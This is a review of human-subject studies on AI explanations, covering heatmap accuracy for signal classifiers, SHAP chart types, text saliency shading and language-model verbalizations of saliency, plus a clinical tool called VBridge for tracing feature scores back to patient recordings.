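In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree to predict how an AI would classify artificial signals. They designed the task so that neither expertise nor a quick look at the picture would help.

Each signal was a randomly wandering line of 200 time steps, with a 30-step peak (class A) or valley (class B) added at a random position. The line already had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one did not stand out. The heatmap showed where it was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants had to look at the shape of the curve under the colour.

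Participants practised on 20 signals, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then predicted the answers for 20 more without feedback. One group saw heatmaps that coloured exactly the right region. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the coloured region sideways until it overlapped the right one by 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

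| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. At 85%, mean accuracy was 0.066 lower than at 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.148 to a rise of 0.017. The researchers had decided that a loss of 0.10, or two extra mistakes in 20, would be large enough to matter. The interval includes both no loss and losses greater than 0.10, so the comparison is inconclusive and doesn't show that 85% is good enough.

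The step from 70% to 55% lowered accuracy by only 0.019, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of 0.10. They interpret this as a sign of a threshold below which further errors in the heatmap do no more harm. But the 70% group's accuracy was already only 0.544, so even a fall to the 0.5 expected from guessing would have been a loss of just 0.044.

A heatmap covering more than half of the right region was almost useless, possibly because half a peak looks like a slope. A rising line at the edge of the colour could be the first half of a peak or the second half of a valley, and the reader has to look outside the coloured region to tell which.

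Even the correct heatmaps helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of 20 answers, while many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. The shifted heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone a little worse at it.

Some participants also predicted well without correctly describing the rule. Of the 23 successful participants in the 100% group, 12 named the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two described none. Some may have learned to match shapes to answers without being able to state the rule. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the colours, not the curve underneath.

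Participants' perceived understanding was much higher than their actual understanding. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, 37% (about 18 people) still agreed, although only two people in that group could name the pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 in the 100% group, but the correlations were mostly near zero in the other groups. Asking users whether an explanation makes sense is therefore a poor way to detect that it is wrong.

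The experiment was tightly controlled because it used no real classifier. The researchers chose each signal's class and presented it as the AI's answer, so a heatmap counted as correct if it covered the place where they had added the feature. A real network might react only to the edge of a peak, and a real attribution method might scatter its errors over the signal instead of shifting one block. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, whereas people often need explanations most when a model is wrong.

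Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment did not test whether the 70% group would have done better without one. An overlap of 85% also does not correspond to any particular infidelity or deletion score, so the experiment cannot show whether the differences between real methods in published benchmarks are large enough for users to notice.

### Three charts of the same scores

With tabular data, the choice is often between types of chart. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three common ones. A bar chart shows each feature's score as a bar to the left or right of zero. A waterfall chart lays the bars end to end, from the average prediction to the prediction being explained, so readers can see them add up. A force plot puts the scores in a single strip, with positive scores on one side of the prediction and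 negative scores on the other.

The model predicted house prices in Boston from 12 features, such as the number of rooms and the local crime rate. In the first experiment, 267 people each used two of the charts and answered nine questions per chart. Two questions were about which features mattered most, four were about the direction of their effects, and three required adding scores together.

On the questions about the most important features, the force plot had a coefficient of −0.74 relative to the bar chart, with a standard error of 0.21. The waterfall chart's coefficient was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.23, so it did not differ significantly from the bar chart. These coefficients are in log-odds. Converting the fitted model into probabilities gives the following chances that a typical participant answers correctly:

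| Question | Bar chart | Waterfall chart | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most? | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| In which direction do they work? | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| What do they add up to? | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Waterfall charts are meant to make addition easier. The estimate for addition questions is higher with them, but the difference could be due to chance. Waterfall charts did have a small advantage when people used them second, so some practice may help.

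Collaris and colleagues then redesigned the waterfall chart to read from top to bottom, and the force plot to show positive scores on the right, as the other charts do. They tested these versions on 279 more people, for a total of 546. The new designs did not clearly improve results, but the force plot's disadvantage also became less clear. They conclude that the force plot is consistently worse, which is slightly stronger than the second experiment supports. Their advice to use plain bar charts is still reasonable, since no more complicated chart did better.

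People's opinions of the charts matched their performance more closely than in the heatmap experiment. People rated the force plot as less informative in the first experiment, and those who found a chart more informative tended to answer more questions correctly. The exception, in the combined data, was that people who reported more knowledge of AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly worse.

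The most worrying result is that, with all three charts, participants drew conclusions that the scores don't support, despite clear labels and tidy bars. Two questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, and 91% of participants thought that it would rise or fall. Shapley values cannot answer this question, since a house with few rooms may get a negative score for rooms even if another room would raise the predicted price. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people also relied on common sense, such as the belief that crime lowers house prices.

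The quiz tested whether people could read the charts, which is easier than predicting what the model will do with another house. No group saw the scores as a plain list of numbers, so the quiz cannot show whether charting them helps.

### Bars or coloured words?

Older research on text compares charts with heatmaps directly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people short reviews in which darker shading meant a higher importance score. Participants then rated how important a given word had been to the model. The scores were random, so a word's shade was the only correct guide to its importance.

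Shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Longer words also got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, probably because they have a larger coloured area. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings too, so people partly rated what they themselves would have found important in a review.

In a further experiment, 60 people saw Integrated Gradients scores as either shading or bars separate from the text. The bars removed the effect of word length but left most of the other biases. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the word-length effect for coloured text with SHAP values and sentences from Wikipedia, so the effect does not depend on one attribution method.

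A similar bias might affect heatmaps of signals. On an ECG, the T wave is usually wider than the QRS complex, so the same shade covers more of the page and could make the T wave look more important. This is only a guess, because people may read a trace differently from a sentence. A bar chart with one bar for each named part of the heartbeat would avoid the problem, but someone would first have to divide the signal into those parts.

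### Should a language model write the explanation?

The same scores can also be described in words. In *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022, later revised), Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues asked ten people with a background in computational linguistics to predict a text classifier's answers. Participants saw the original text with a heatmap, with sentences that a program had filled in from a template, or with a summary by the language model GPT-3.5.

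| Measure | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, film reviews | 90.8% | 87.5% | **94.1%** |
| Correct predictions, news articles | **79.8%** | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Helpfulness out of 7, film reviews | 4.73 | 4.46 | **5.80** |
| Helpfulness out of 7, news articles | 5.26 | 4.65 | **5.63** |

People found the GPT-3.5 summaries the most helpful for both film reviews and news articles, but their predictions for news articles were slightly less accurate with the summaries. More than a quarter of the film-review summaries misreported negative scores. One summary replaced "good premise" with "bad premise", and another described two of the lowest-scored words as important.

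Its success with film reviews is also hard to interpret because GPT-3.5 added information about what words mean, and its output cast doubt on more than half of the classifier's wrong answers without being prompted to. A reader can use such hints to guess the answer without learning anything from the attribution, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation.

These error rates date from 2023, and language models have improved greatly since then. In the master's thesis *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) applied a more recent approach to networks that recognise activities from motion sensors. The language model wrote faithful explanations only when the prompt highlighted the time steps with the most influential scores. It also needed extra rules to keep it from inventing details based on its general knowledge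 of such sensors.

In a survey of experts and non-experts, people preferred the language model's text to template sentences, and most found text with a chart most helpful. The earlier preference for fluent text therefore extends to sensor data, but the survey collected opinions and did not establish whether readers could better predict the classifier's output.

Some of the errors are easy to prevent. A program can insert the scores into the text itself, or check every number and sign in a finished summary against the originals. Plausible additions are harder to catch, such as a claim that a high drug dose is dangerous when the score shows only that the model relies on the dose.

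### Linking a number back to the signal

With sensor data, a feature such as "trend of blood pressure" doesn't show a doctor when the pressure changed. A heatmap shows when something unusual happened, but not what it was. *VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that starts with named features and lets the user trace them back to the original recording.

They developed it with six clinicians at a children's hospital in China, for models that predict complications after heart surgery. The data covered 1,826 patients, a quarter of whom had complications. The models used laboratory results, facts about the patient and the operation, and summaries of vital signs such as the mean, spread and trend. VBridge works in several steps:

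1. It lists the SHAP scores as bars, and groups the summaries of each signal so that users can see one total for "pulse" before opening the details.
2. It marks values outside the normal range for similar patients without complications. All six clinicians had asked for such reference values.
3. It can reset one abnormal value to the edge of the normal range and show the new prediction.
4. It draws lines from each feature to the measurements behind it, and highlights the periods that influenced the feature most.

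One clinician used it to examine a high predicted risk of heart complications for a two-month-old infant. The length of the operation and the time on a heart-lung machine, both unusually long, had the largest scores. Resetting either one to the normal range made no noticeable difference to the prediction, so the clinician concluded that other factors were also important. Showing users both the score and the effect of changing the value helps prevent the mistake that nearly everyone made in the house-price quiz.

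The clinician then opened the recordings to find out why the infant's lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, had risen. The clinician first suspected the heart-lung machine, but lactate was already high when the machine took over. A sudden drop in pulse half an hour earlier seemed a better explanation. A list of averages could not have shown this order of events.

VBridge chooses which periods of a recording to highlight by replacing short stretches with a straight line and recalculating the feature. A highlight on the pulse therefore shows which period determined a feature such as the mean pulse, but does not directly show which period changed the prediction. The clinician nonetheless took the highlights as evidence of what the model had used, and was surprised that they mostly did not cover the sudden drop.

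A second clinician first looked at an 11-month-old's records and judged complications unlikely, while the model predicted a high risk of lung complications. The clinician changed their mind after seeing that two blood measurements had high scores. One was a carbon monoxide test, which the clinician had never used for this purpose but thought worth studying further.

It is unknown whether that change of mind was an improvement. The case studies record what two clinicians thought and planned to do, and both had helped to design the system. In all, four clinicians gave favourable feedback, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether VBridge made anyone's predictions more accurate or improved their understanding of the model. They also warn that people who see the model's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it.

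A forward-simulation experiment could provide the missing comparison. Four groups of clinicians would examine the same recordings and the same model. One group would see a list of feature scores, one a bar chart linked to the signal, one a heatmap, and one no explanation. They would then predict the model's output for new patients, and for the same patients after one measurement had changed. The second task matters because a clinician can learn to guess the model's usual output while still mistakenly believing that a large score shows what treatment would achieve.
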